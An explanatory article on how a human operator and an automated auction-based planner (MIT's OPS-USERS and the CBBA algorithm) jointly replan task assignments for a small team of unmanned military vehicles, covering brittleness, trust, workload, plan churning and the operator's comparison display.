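# Human-automation collaborative replanning of multi-UAV task assignments

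## One operator, several vehicles and an automated planner

In human-automation collaborative replanning, a human operator and an automated planner together revise the task assignments of a team of unmanned vehicles during a mission. The planner is software that proposes which vehicle should do which task, and when. The operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and the vehicles then fly, sail or drive themselves.

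The most detailed experiments on this arrangement come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In their mission, one operator is in charge of four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), a fixed-wing UAV and an unmanned boat, which all search for targets, and an armed UAV. An unknown number of targets move about the area, and each may be friendly, hostile or of unknown allegiance. The operator has to find as many as possible, track the hostile and unknown ones, and have the armed UAV destroy the hostile ones. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, ran this mission in ten-minute sessions on OPS-USERS, short for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (a UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any type). The map initially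 shows the terrain but no targets. When a vehicle's sensors detect a target, the operator has to identify it and assign it a priority. The operator must also answer messages from a command centre and approve every missile launch, and every vehicle must return to base before its fuel runs out.

### What the planner does

When the fixed-wing aircraft finds a hostile target, some vehicle must return later to check where the target has gone. Choosing that vehicle is a task assignment. A plan, or schedule, consists of the task assignments for the whole team and the order and times of the tasks. Replanning means replacing the plan during the mission. In OPS-USERS, the operator must approve the new plan before the vehicles receive it, though the vehicles may still trade tasks among themselves afterwards. The planner ranks plans using an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a number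 called the plan score. The formula might give more credit for high-priority tasks than for low-priority ones, and less for a task that a vehicle reaches late.

If any of four vehicles could do any of ten tasks, there would be about a million (4¹⁰) ways to divide the tasks, and roughly a billion possible plans once the order of each vehicle's tasks is counted. Constraints rule out many of these plans (only the armed aircraft can attack, for example), while new targets keep changing the task list. According to Cummings and colleagues, software takes seconds to produce a plan, while people take minutes or hours. Their own planner, which divides the tasks by a kind of auction, handled four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second.

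Planning quickly means accepting plans that may not be optimal. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from the same MIT group, notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best plan without computing time growing explosively as the problem grows. In a mission with moving targets, the best plan would probably not stay the best for long. The operator needs a good plan within seconds and a new one when circumstances change.

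OPS-USERS requires the operator and the automated planner to collaborate. The operator cannot steer an individual vehicle or assign it a task directly, and instead sets goals for the planner, such as an area to search. The planner needs the operator's consent to change which tasks the team is pursuing. Clare contrasts this design, which has no manual or fully automatic mode, with earlier systems in which the operator could take over one vehicle or adjust the level of automation.

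### Brittleness

An optimization algorithm can account only for the quantities, goals and constraints that its designers thought important and specified in advance. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. If the weather worsens, a vehicle breaks down or headquarters changes the objective, the algorithm may keep producing plans that score well by a formula that no longer fits the mission, and the score won't show that anything is wrong. The US Department of Defense, though otherwise enthusiastic about autonomy, warned in a 2011 roadmap quoted by Clare that such algorithms may "fail, and fail badly" in situations they were not programmed for.

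Cummings and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their planner, all of them defensible. The planner maintains a map of probabilities for where undiscovered targets may be and updates it as the vehicles search. The map's model of target motion assumes that targets do not react to the vehicles, so it will fail if a target hides when an aircraft comes near. The planner also does not account for uncertainty about a vehicle's health or about whether a task will go as intended. It computes search paths only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with path length.

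Clare describes the situation as a mismatch among the real world, the model of it that engineers built into the planner, and the operator's mental model. Any two of these can differ. In the case of the hiding target, the engineers' model wrongly has the target still moving at its expected speed. The operator may have guessed that the target is hiding but have the wrong inlet in mind. An operator who hasn't been told about the motion model may see an aircraft searching open water and attribute this to a malfunction, or suppose that the planner has information the operator lacks.

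The plan score comes entirely from the engineers' model. If an operator overrides the planner and the score drops, the new plan is worse by that model's formula, but the operator may still have been right about the target.

The standard remedy is to keep a person in the loop, which Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call the typical "safety valve" for systems whose designers could not foresee every situation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had already tested how well this works by giving 30 commercial airline pilots four problems in which bad weather lay across the planned route. Ten pilots had to sketch their own detours, while the computer filled in fuel, arrival times and altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest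 route within limits they set on turbulence and precipitation. The remaining ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a detour without being asked.

The researchers chose one of the problems, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the software handled it badly. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, and under the strictest limits it produced an eastern detour between two severe thunderstorm cells that might well have merged. One of the ten pilots who sketched routes chose that detour, compared with three of the ten who could request a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups of ten, that difference could easily be due to chance.

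A flight from Portland to the Chicago area gives firmer evidence of the same influence. In each group with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path, which turned close around a storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did so, and six kept farther away. No route was wrong, but the pilots reached their choices differently. Those who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the bend around the storm and saw how little room there was if the forecast proved wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and found it satisfactory.

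The pilots who took the bad route to San Antonio did more than obey the computer. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of detour in detail. Several of them planned a western route, saw moderate turbulence late in the flight, rejected the route for that reason alone and returned to the computer's suggestion, which was already on the screen. One said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route after all.

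Pilots who sketched their own routes also sometimes chose poor ones. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm and into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes than going north. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western detour required. A person can catch some of a planner's errors, but seeing the planner's suggestion changes what the person examines and therefore which errors they are likely to catch.

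### Trust, workload and goals

Clare identifies three problems that arise when operators work with a brittle planner in real time: they may trust the planner too much or too little, their workload may become excessive, and their goals may differ from those in the objective function.

Trust here is the operator's attitude that the planner will help achieve the operator's goals under uncertainty. It is calibrated when it matches what the planner can do. Operators with too little trust may spend too much time replanning and adjusting the schedule. Those with too much trust accept poor plans, and Clare points to costly and deadly accidents in other fields where people relied too heavily on automation. Trust also changes during a mission, depending on the operator's initial attitude and how the planner behaves. Low trust is a particular problem in OPS-USERS because an operator who has lost confidence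 in the planner must keep working with it.

For workload, the MIT group used a measure called utilization, the percentage of mission time that an operator is busy with tasks:

utilization = (time busy with tasks ÷ total mission time) × 100

Creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, answering messages and replanning all count as busy time, but monitoring does not. Earlier studies had found that performance can drop significantly when utilization exceeds 70%, or seven busy minutes in a ten-minute session. Utilization is a rough measure, because an operator studying the map intently for a lost target counts as idle. A very busy operator has little attention left to judge whether a proposed plan makes sense, and that judgement is the reason for having an operator. Too little work can also do harm by causing boredom and fatigue.

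The mismatch of goals is the least visible of these problems because it can occur when nobody has made a mistake. An objective function stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas an operator's priorities shift as the mission develops, and Clare doubts that a single, static formula can easily express what "optimal" means in such conditions. Operators may also care more about having a workable plan at once than about having the best plan later. In the flight-planning study, pilots planned a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans around a thunderstorm that was drifting slowly to the northeast. The detour north of the storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but ten of the 30 pilots went south for a wider margin. A program that searches for the shortest route within fixed weather limits has no term for that preference.

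The three problems can make one another worse. An overloaded operator loses track of the situation and intervenes at the wrong moments, which harms the mission. The operator then trusts the planner less and intervenes more often, which adds to the workload.

### Origins of the research and present use

Researchers modelled how people schedule work under pressure before they studied people working with planning software. Clare cites Tulga and Sheridan, who in 1980 simulated how a person divides attention among competing tasks without help from an algorithm. Layton and colleagues studied people planning with an algorithm, but for the route of a single aircraft. Meanwhile, engineers were developing planning algorithms for teams of unmanned vehicles, and the Department of Defense hoped to have one operator control several vehicles, where one vehicle usually needed several operators. According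 to Cummings and colleagues, nobody had yet studied how an operator interacts with a decentralized planner, in which each vehicle computes its own part of the plan, or whether the operator's involvement would improve or degrade the result.

OPS-USERS was built to answer that question. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work through a technology-transfer contract, and Aurora Flight Sciences, an aerospace company, guided it. MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory, which Cummings directed, and its Aerospace Controls Laboratory also contributed. The people who built the system also ran the experiments on it, so comparable findings from other groups are especially valuable.

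Single operators now control several drones at once on the battlefield, mostly in small groups on narrow missions. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, and that the Ukrainian firm Swarmer has put one scout and two bombers under a single operator and tested groups of up to 25. A Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns a raid by five bomber drones to one pilot to save manpower, according to Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026). In the cargo system described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. Such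 software calculates routes to a point the operator has chosen, so it does less than a planner that decides which vehicle does which task. The United States is at an earlier stage. One soldier supervised three strike drones against separate targets in a live-fire test, according to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), and the Pentagon's software for mixed fleets was still in development in November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators in that programme's prize competition consider whether each entry lightens the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, and the Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

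## How the planner assigns tasks and when it recomputes them

The OPS-USERS vehicles divide tasks among themselves by auction, without an auctioneer. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the method, called the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA). Each vehicle calculates how much every task would add to the score of its own plan and sends these figures as bids to the vehicles it can reach by radio. The vehicle with the highest bid for a task gets it.

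### The auction step by step

CBBA searches for the highest-scoring assignment that gives no task to more than one vehicle and no vehicle more than a set number of tasks. An assignment's score is the sum of the vehicles' scores, and each vehicle's score depends only on its own tasks and path. A vehicle can therefore compute its bids without information about where the others are or where they are going.

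The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the bundle-building phase, each vehicle claims tasks one at a time. The value of a task *j* to a vehicle is its marginal gain:

gain(*j*) = maxₙ S(*p* with *j* inserted after the *n*-th task) − S(*p*)

Here *p* is the vehicle's path, the tasks in the order it would carry them out, and S is the score of a path. The vehicle tries the new task at every position in its path, keeps the position that gives the highest score, and bids the resulting increase in score. It considers only tasks for which its bid would beat the highest bid it has on record, claims the one with the largest increase, and repeats the calculation with the longer path. It stops when its bundle is full or it cannot outbid the other vehicles for any remaining task. The bundle lists the tasks in the order the vehicle claimed them, which may differ from their order in the path.

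In the conflict-resolution phase, each vehicle sends its neighbours the highest bid it has recorded for every task, which vehicle made that bid, and time stamps showing how recent its information about each other vehicle is. The receiving vehicle uses the time stamps to decide whether to adopt the sender's entry for a task, erase its own entry or leave it unchanged. If another vehicle has outbid it for a task, it drops that task and every task it claimed afterwards. It then resumes building its bundle, and the fleet repeats this process until no vehicle changes its bundle.

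A small example shows both phases. Vehicle A starts at position 0 on a line and vehicle B at position 10, and both travel one unit per second. Tasks are located at positions 2, 6 and 9. Each is worth 10 × 0.9ᵗ, where *t* is the arrival time in seconds, so a task loses a tenth of its remaining value with every second of delay.

| Task at | A arrives | A bids | B arrives | B bids | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
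| 2 | 2 s | 8.1 | 8 s | 4.3 | A |
| 6 | 6 s | 5.3 | 4 s | 6.6 | B |
| 9 | 9 s | 3.9 | 1 s | 9.0 | B |

Both vehicles begin by claiming all three tasks. When they exchange bids, A finds that B has outbid it for the task at 6, so A drops that task and the one at 9, which it claimed later. B loses only the task at 2, the last one in its bundle. Neither can then beat the other's winning bids, so the auction ends with A doing one task and B doing two. The total score is about 23.7, the highest of the eight possible divisions.

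In this example A would have lost the task at 9 anyway, but the rule about dropping later tasks matters when the path changes direction. Suppose there is another task at −5, which would be worth 5.9 to A if it went straight there and arrived after five seconds. If A has already claimed the task at 2, it goes there first and reaches −5 after nine seconds, so it bids only 3.9. If A then loses the task at 2, the bid of 3.9 is out of date, and A has to withdraw it and calculate a new one.

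*Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) uses the same kind of time-discounted score, with a separate starting value and discount rate for each task. The quality of the bids depends on how well these numbers are chosen.

### What the auction guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that CBBA settles on an assignment without conflicts if the score has diminishing marginal gains. This means that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has claimed other tasks first:

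gain(*j*, given bundle *b*) ≥ gain(*j*, given *b* and any further tasks)

The condition prevents the bidding from cycling endlessly. If gains can only shrink, no vehicle can later beat the highest bid in the whole fleet, so that task is settled. The same then applies to the highest bid among the remaining tasks. In the example, B's bid of 9.0 settles the task at 9, A's 8.1 settles the task at 2, and B's 6.6 settles the task at 6.

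Taking the highest bid each time does not always give the best total. Suppose each of two vehicles can take only one task, and only the armed one can attack. Tracking a target is worth 10 to the armed vehicle and 9.9 to the unarmed one, while the attack is worth 9.9. The armed vehicle bids 10 and wins the tracking task, leaving no task the unarmed vehicle can do. The total is 10, but swapping the roles would have given 19.8. This is close to the worst case, because CBBA is theoretically guaranteed to reach at least half the optimal score. It did much better in numerical tests, and Bertuccelli and colleagues put it within 93% of the optimum.

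Clusters of tasks can break the condition, so a real mission may not meet it. Bertuccelli and colleagues argue that time-discounted scores do meet it, because a longer path can only delay a vehicle's arrivals. But suppose A has only the task at −5 in its path. Adding the task at 2 gains 6.1, because A collects 8.1 there but loses 2.0 by arriving late at −5. A second task right beside the one at 2 would then gain the full 8.1, because adding it would not delay A any further at −5. The proof does not cover this case, in which the gain rises.

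Adding up the vehicles' scores separately is another limitation, because some tasks have value only in combination, such as an attack that requires another vehicle to keep the target in view. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extends CBBA to tasks whose value depends on whether another task is assigned or on the relative timing of the two. A vehicle may bid optimistically, expecting another to take the companion task, or pessimistically, waiting until one has.

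The vehicles also need to communicate with one another. Cummings and colleagues state the guarantee for a strongly connected network, in which any vehicle can send a message to any other, through intermediaries if necessary. The vehicles don't need to agree about the state of the world, because they settle conflicts by comparing bids. A vehicle with the wrong position for a target will still end up in a conflict-free plan, but it may have won a task that another vehicle should be doing.

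The auction can fail to settle when messages are lost. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares five allocation methods, including an asynchronous form of CBBA in which vehicles do not wait for one another between rounds. With perfect message delivery, all five could generally produce complete allocations. Across 4,500 trials, however, 1,447 attempts reached the 500-round limit without finishing, and 1,430 ended with tasks missing or in dispute. Asynchronous CBBA often found a workable allocation but failed to keep it. These figures pool all five methods, so they do not give a failure rate for CBBA itself, but they show how much the guarantee depends on the radio link.

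### The central planner and the onboard planners

OPS-USERS runs its planning software in two places. At the ground station, a program called the central mission manager holds the list of tasks and runs its own copy of the task planner to test whether the fleet can carry out a given set. It also answers what-if queries and produces the candidate plans that the operator sees. Once the operator approves a plan, the manager sends the set of tasks to the vehicles.

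Each vehicle carries its own planning module, and these modules run the auction for the approved tasks. The vehicles can trade tasks without first contacting the ground station, so they can make small repairs to the plan faster and continue if the link to the operator breaks. Each added vehicle also adds a processor, and no single failure disables the planner.

The onboard modules run once a second, and each time the vehicles share their positions, intended paths and latest estimates of where the targets are. The ground station can typically offer a new, theoretically better plan about every ten seconds, although the experimenters held plans back to control how often they prompted the operator.

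New tasks arise constantly, even if nobody intervenes. Vehicles track known targets intermittently. When a vehicle finishes tracking a target, it creates another tracking task, timed by how quickly the target's position is becoming uncertain. If the uncertainty grows too large, the planner treats the target as lost and starts searching for it again. Identifying a target as hostile creates an attack task. The planner schedules refuelling without the operator and sometimes sends a vehicle back early if that leaves more time for other tasks.

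Obstacles add to the computation. Bertuccelli and colleagues ran the auction with straight-line distances and then rerouted any blocked paths, because much of the work of calculating detours during bidding would be wasted when vehicles lost tasks. On a 1.2 GHz computer, problems with three to seven vehicles, three to seven targets and three obstacles took less than a second on average. Seven vehicles, 16 targets and eight obstacles took 2.4 seconds on average and 4.7 at most. The method assumes that obstacles are small compared with the distances flown. If a no-fly zone is large, a vehicle can win a task because it is nearest in a straight line, and then have to fly a long detour.

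### Why the search is short-sighted

OPS-USERS vehicles do most of their searching between other tasks. A vehicle that has to leave at once for its next task takes the quickest route. If it has time to spare, it either loiters near its last task or searches, depending on a setting the operator chooses for each vehicle before the mission.

The probability map that guides the search consists of cells. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the planner updates the probability *p* that the cell contains at least one undiscovered target:

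new *p* = old *p* × (1 − *f*)

If a cell has a 20% chance of containing a target and the sensor covers three quarters of the cell, the formula lowers the chance to 5%. Full coverage lowers it to zero, which is correct only if the sensor never misses a target within its view.

Targets also move, so the planner spreads probability between neighbouring cells. In each time step, the chance that a target passes from one cell to a particular neighbour is

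*v* × *dt* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

where *v* is the expected speed of the targets, *dt* the length of the time step, *n* the number of neighbouring cells without obstacles, and *e* the length of the cell's edge in that direction. With targets moving at 10 metres per second and cells 500 metres wide with four open neighbours, each neighbour receives 0.5% of a cell's probability every second. An area that a vehicle has just searched slowly becomes worth searching again. The rate depends on a target speed that somebody estimated before the mission.

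To choose a path, the vehicle lists every route it could take over its next four waypoints, adds up the probabilities of the cells its sensor would cover along each, and picks the route with the highest total. Cells that another vehicle's path will already cover don't count, which keeps the fleet from searching the same place twice. Routes are limited to four waypoints so that the calculation can finish within the one-second planning cycle. A vehicle with three directions to choose from at each waypoint would have 81 routes of four waypoints, 6,561 of eight and more than half a million of twelve.

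The drawback is that a vehicle's path calculation leaves out anything beyond the fourth waypoint. For example, if each cell of open water has a 1% chance of containing a target and an unsearched inlet six waypoints away has a 30% chance, every four-waypoint route is worth about 4%, including those that lead towards the inlet. The calculation therefore does not favour heading there, even though the probability map includes the inlet's 30% chance and a six-waypoint route into it would be worth 35%.

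An operator looking at the whole map can see the gap and create a search task in the inlet. That task goes into the auction with the others, and the vehicle that wins it travels to the inlet even if the water on the way is hardly worth searching. Once there, the vehicle goes back to using the short-range calculation, which works well for local search.

### Churning

A planner that can recompute every second may, if its data are noisy, keep switching vehicles between tasks even though nothing in the world has changed. Engineers call this churning. Bertuccelli and colleagues warn that CBBA can be extremely sensitive to noise in its inputs, and that in the worst case the assignments never settle.

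This can happen with just one vehicle and two targets. The vehicle starts at position 0, and the targets, both hostile, are at −5 and 5. As before, the vehicle moves one unit per second and a target loses a tenth of its value with each second of delay. A hostile target is worth 10 at the start and an unknown one 5. Each second, the sensor misreads one of the two targets as unknown, alternating between them.

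At the start, the target at 5 appears hostile and the target at −5 unknown, so the planner sends the vehicle right. One second later the vehicle is at position 1 and the readings have swapped. Visiting the right target first would now score 5.6 and visiting the left one first would score 6.2, so the planner turns the vehicle round. After another second it is back at 0, the readings have swapped again, and the sequence repeats. Each decision is correct given the latest data, but after a minute the vehicle has reached neither target. If it had kept to its first plan, it would have visited both within 15 seconds.

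Bertuccelli and colleagues compare such a planner to a control system that reacts so fast that it follows the noise in its sensors. They also suggest that constant reassignment is bad for a human supervisor and could lead to more errors. An operator who has just worked out why an aircraft is heading north has to start again when it turns south, even if the turn is only a response to noise.

*The Irrational Machine*, a 2025 work on faults in robot planning, uses the term "plan churn" for robots that keep revising the first steps of a path because of tiny drifts in their cost estimates or slow shifts in the weights given to risk, time and energy. The robot stops and starts, while the eventual cost of the path hardly changes. These causes are deterministic rather than noise, so better sensors alone would not fix the problem.

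### Keeping a plan stable

The two main ways to reduce churning are to smooth the data before planning and to penalise changes to the plan. Either would work in the example. If the planner averaged the last two readings, both targets would be worth 7.5 after the first second, and the vehicle would continue towards the one on the right because it is nearer. If the planner deducted one point from any plan that changed the vehicle's next task, the score for turning round would fall from 6.2 to 5.2, below the 5.6 for carrying on. By the third second, the vehicle is so close to the target on the right that going there first scores higher even with the unfavourable reading.

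Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use both methods. Their planner minimizes a cost, to which they add a charge for changing the plan:

total cost = ordinary cost + λ × (sum of all changes in assignment since the last plan)

The parameter λ balances stability against responsiveness. At zero, the previous plan has no effect on the new one, and at large values the planner keeps old assignments. Because the penalty is proportional to the size of each change, the planner tends to change only a few assignments. Penalizing the squared changes instead would tend to spread small adjustments over the whole team, which would be harder for a person to follow. Designers can adjust the penalty during a mission in response to earlier plan changes, so that the planner filters out rapid fluctuations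 but still follows slower ones.

Cline and colleagues also limit the planner to recomputing at a slow regular rate and whenever a robot's condition changes. The software judges a robot's condition by comparing its actual progress with its expected progress, and acts only after several warnings in a row. If the errors in successive readings are independent and each reading has a 5% chance of causing a false warning, requiring three warnings in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in 8,000. This requirement also delays the planner's response to a real fault by at least two readings.

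Cline and colleagues tested the system in simulation with four robots and three tasks. In one run, a robot's measurements became noisy at step 25 and the software declared a fault at step 36. Another robot left its own task to take over the faulty robot's, an idle robot took the task it had left, and the fourth robot kept its task. In a second run, only the idle robot had to take on a new task. In each run, the robots' capabilities left only one way to cover all three tasks, so a planner without the penalty for reassignment would have had to make the same changes. They report no figures from runs without the penalty. The experiment shows that the method can respond to a fault, but not how much unnecessary reassignment the penalty prevents.

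*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) describes a planner for building sites that penalizes changes to both the assignments and the timetable, and leaves tasks already under way untouched. *The Irrational Machine* proposes replacing a plan only if the new one is better by a set margin, then carrying out the new plan's first few steps without reconsidering them unless something overrides the commitment. An operator can understand this rule without knowing the mathematics.

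All these remedies risk delaying the response to a real change, because a single reading is not enough to distinguish a real change from a sensor error. If the target on the right in the example had turned out to be unknown, the charge would have kept the vehicle going towards the less valuable target first and lost about 0.7 points. A designer who knows how noisy the sensors are can choose a sensible compromise, but a setting that suits slow-moving boats may be too slow for targets that scatter when they hear an aircraft.

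The OPS-USERS ground station also applies a margin, normally alerting the operator only when a new plan is predicted to perform at least 10% better than the current one. In the example, turning round looked 12% better, so it would have triggered an alert. The operator's approval does not prevent churning on board either, because the vehicles can keep trading the approved tasks every second.

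## How the operator accepts, tests or changes a proposed plan

An OPS-USERS operator works with two displays, a map and a schedule comparison tool. The map shows the vehicles, the known targets, the search tasks and a timeline of events, with grey shading where undiscovered targets may be. In the experiments, the operator had one monitor and could see only one display at a time, because Cummings and colleagues had in mind someone moving about in the field with only a laptop. An operator comparing plans therefore could not watch the map.

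### From the alert to the vehicles

A small plot in the corner of the map shows the proposed plan's predicted score in red and the current score in blue, for example 112 and 100. Cummings and colleagues call the blue figure "actual performance", but Clare's 2013 thesis describes it as the current plan's score, calculated from the objective function like the predicted score. A rising blue line therefore does not mean that the vehicles have found more targets.

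When the proposed plan scores sufficiently higher than the current one, the replan button turns green and flashes, and the operator hears an alert. Cummings and colleagues set the threshold at a 10% improvement for ten-minute missions. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) gives a threshold of 5% for a later experiment with 20-minute missions. (The paper on the earlier experiment came out in 2012, after this thesis.) A plan that scores 7% higher would trigger an alert under the 5% rule but not under the 10% rule, so the lower threshold alerts the operator to more improvements but also interrupts more often. An operator who thinks the current plan is good enough may not care about a 5% gain, and one who dislikes the current plan can press the button at any time, even without an alert.

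Pressing the button opens the comparison tool, which shows three figures side by side. The grey one on the left represents the current plan, and the green one on the right represents the planner's latest proposal. The blue one in the middle represents the working plan, which is the operator's draft and starts as a copy of the proposal.

If the proposal leaves out a search of an inlet where the operator suspects a boat is hiding, the operator can run a what-if query by dragging that task from the unassigned tasks into a triangle labelled "assign". The planner then tries to build a plan that includes it. If it succeeds, the result becomes the working plan and the blue figure changes, so the operator can see what would be given up for the search. For example, if a low-priority target would have to go untracked, the part of the figure for low-priority tasks loses some of its colour.

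If the planner cannot fit the task in, the task pops back out of the triangle. There may be too little time or fuel, or higher-priority tasks may have taken up the vehicles. The operator could raise a search task's priority to compete with those tasks, but this would not help if the vehicles were short of fuel. Some participants wanted to know why the planner had rejected a task, and Clare recommended in the 2010 thesis that the display give the reason in words or graphically.

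Other scheduling tools let the user overrule a constraint. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues) describes a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network that recommended plans even when no plan could satisfy every constraint. The user chose which violations to accept and made room for emergency requests. Overruling a constraint makes sense if it is a preference or a booking that somebody can move, but it would be dangerous if the constraint were a drone's fuel limit.

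The operator finishes by accepting the working plan or the original proposal, or by cancelling and keeping the current plan. The ground station sends the vehicles nothing until the operator accepts a plan. It then sends them a list of tasks in order of priority, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves by auction. The operator's approval therefore covers a task, such as searching the inlet, but not the choice of aircraft for it.

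Clare analyzed 20-minute missions that 30 people each performed twice. Operators ran a what-if query on about 17% of the proposed plans at the start of a mission. This share rose to nearly 33% after five minutes and then stayed roughly level, so operators still decided on about two thirds of the proposals without trying to force a task in.

### What the coloured figures show

Each figure in the comparison tool has a grid above and a ladder below. The grid shows the area that the vehicles are expected to search under the plan. The ladder has one level for each task priority (high, medium and low), and each level fills to show the percentage of those tasks that the plan includes. If there are four high-priority tasks and the plan includes three, the top level is three-quarters full.

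The figure with the most colour represents the best plan. Human-factors researchers call this a configural display, which combines several values into one shape. An operator under time pressure can compare shapes at a glance, without the memory and arithmetic needed to compare three columns of numbers.

The two figures are easy to compare when one has more colour everywhere. If the green figure has the fuller grid and the blue one the fuller ladder, the operator has to decide whether the extra area is worth a missed task, and can't do that by comparing amounts of colour. The ladder also leaves out timing. It shows a task as assigned whether a vehicle will reach it in one minute or eight, a difference that matters a great deal if the target is moving. The grid is the planner's estimate, so it includes any error in the planner's assumptions. How a display presents plan quality also affects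 how much operators trust the planner.

### Four ways to intervene

Clare distinguishes four kinds of intervention, each of which affects a different part of the planner's problem.

| Intervention | What the operator does | What it changes for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Search task | Marks an area on the map | The list of tasks |
| Replan | Asks for a new plan | No rule or goal; the planner solves the problem again with current data |
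| What-if query | Forces one task into the plan | The constraints |
| Change of objective function | Selects what matters most | The formula for the plan score |

To create a search task, the operator right-clicks on the map and sets a priority and a time window. The vehicles do not act on the task until the operator accepts a plan that includes it. This is easy to forget because the task appears on the map immediately. In a 2010 questionnaire after the practice session, Clare asked participants whether they understood that they had to accept a plan before the vehicles would carry out new tasks.

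With what-if queries, the operator corrects a plan one task at a time. If the objective function gives searching too little weight, the operator may have to force in one search task after another and do it again at the next replan. Changing the objective function addresses the cause, and Clare expected this to save time, but participants who could change the function did not spend significantly less time in the comparison tool.

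The standard objective function rewarded the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and penalized switching times between vehicles. For the 2010 experiment, Clare replaced it for two of the three groups with a formula built from five quantities:

- the area covered;
- the share of search and loiter tasks in the plan (a loiter task sends the armed aircraft to circle at a chosen point);
- the share of known targets that the vehicles would track;
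- the share of eligible hostile targets that the armed aircraft would attack;
- fuel efficiency.

One group could select only one quantity at a time, and another could select any combination. A selected quantity received a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05. Attacks received zero when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule any without permission. Clare allowed quantities only to be switched on or off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

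Changing the weights can change which plan the planner recommends, even if the operator doesn't edit any tasks. Suppose plan A rates 0.9 for area and 0.2 for tracking, plan B rates 0.5 and 0.8, and the two are equal in everything else. If the planner adds up the weighted ratings and the operator has selected only area, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.54. With only tracking selected, A scores about 0.25 and B about 0.83. With both selected, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.3.

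Some selections had effects that might not be obvious to an operator from their names. When area coverage was the only priority, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks, used their own calculations to decide where to explore, and stopped actively tracking known targets. If an operator selected it hoping to find the boat and then marked the inlet for a search, the vehicles would have ignored that task. The fuel efficiency setting changed the vehicles' speed. At top speed, the aircraft moved 1.6 times as fast as at cruising speed but burned fuel 2.5 times as fast, so a full tank took them only 64% as far.

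The five options describe the mission in terms an operator would use anyway. Clare and colleagues cite a study by Hanson and others, who observed that people scheduling several UAVs with an algorithm thought more about what they wanted to achieve than about numerical optimization. Clare and colleagues also discuss Playbook, an approach in which the operator picks from a set of ready-made "plays". A play is quick to call, but someone must already have written one for the situation, and they doubt that a fixed set would be enough in an uncertain mission.

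### Decisions only the operator can make

All four interventions concern what the team should do, and none lets the operator choose which vehicle does it. This saves the operator the work of tracking which one is nearest or has the most fuel. However, an operator who suspects that an aircraft's camera is faulty cannot directly keep that aircraft off a search, and the planner does not model such faults.

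Only the operator decides how to label a target and whether to approve a missile launch. The operator can change a label later if new intelligence arrives. Clare does not count labelling as an intervention, but labelling also changes the planning problem, because a hostile label creates an attack task. While a launch awaits approval, the armed aircraft stays close to the target, so the operator can take time to decide.

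The launch window was flawed because it gave the operator too few choices. The operator could only approve the attack or cancel it, and cancelling changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. In one of the missions in Clare's 2010 experiment, the orders forbade attacks for the first ten minutes. The ten participants with the standard objective function could not stop the planner from scheduling attacks, so they had to cancel them in this window. All ten did so at least once, and nine did so at least twice. Each cancellation replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and many of these participants failed to restore the labels when the orders changed. The other 20 participants could switch attacks off in the objective function, and they used the cancel button only once between them. Clare recommended adding a way to mark a hostile target as ineligible for attack, so that an operator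 could refuse permission without giving the planner false information.

### Approval or veto

OPS-USERS sends a new plan to the vehicles only if the operator approves it. A system could instead give the operator a limited time to veto the plan before carrying it out. If the operator does nothing, the old plan continues when approval is required, but the new plan takes effect when the operator only has a veto. These approaches are the fifth and sixth steps on a ten-step scale of automation that Clare reproduces from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

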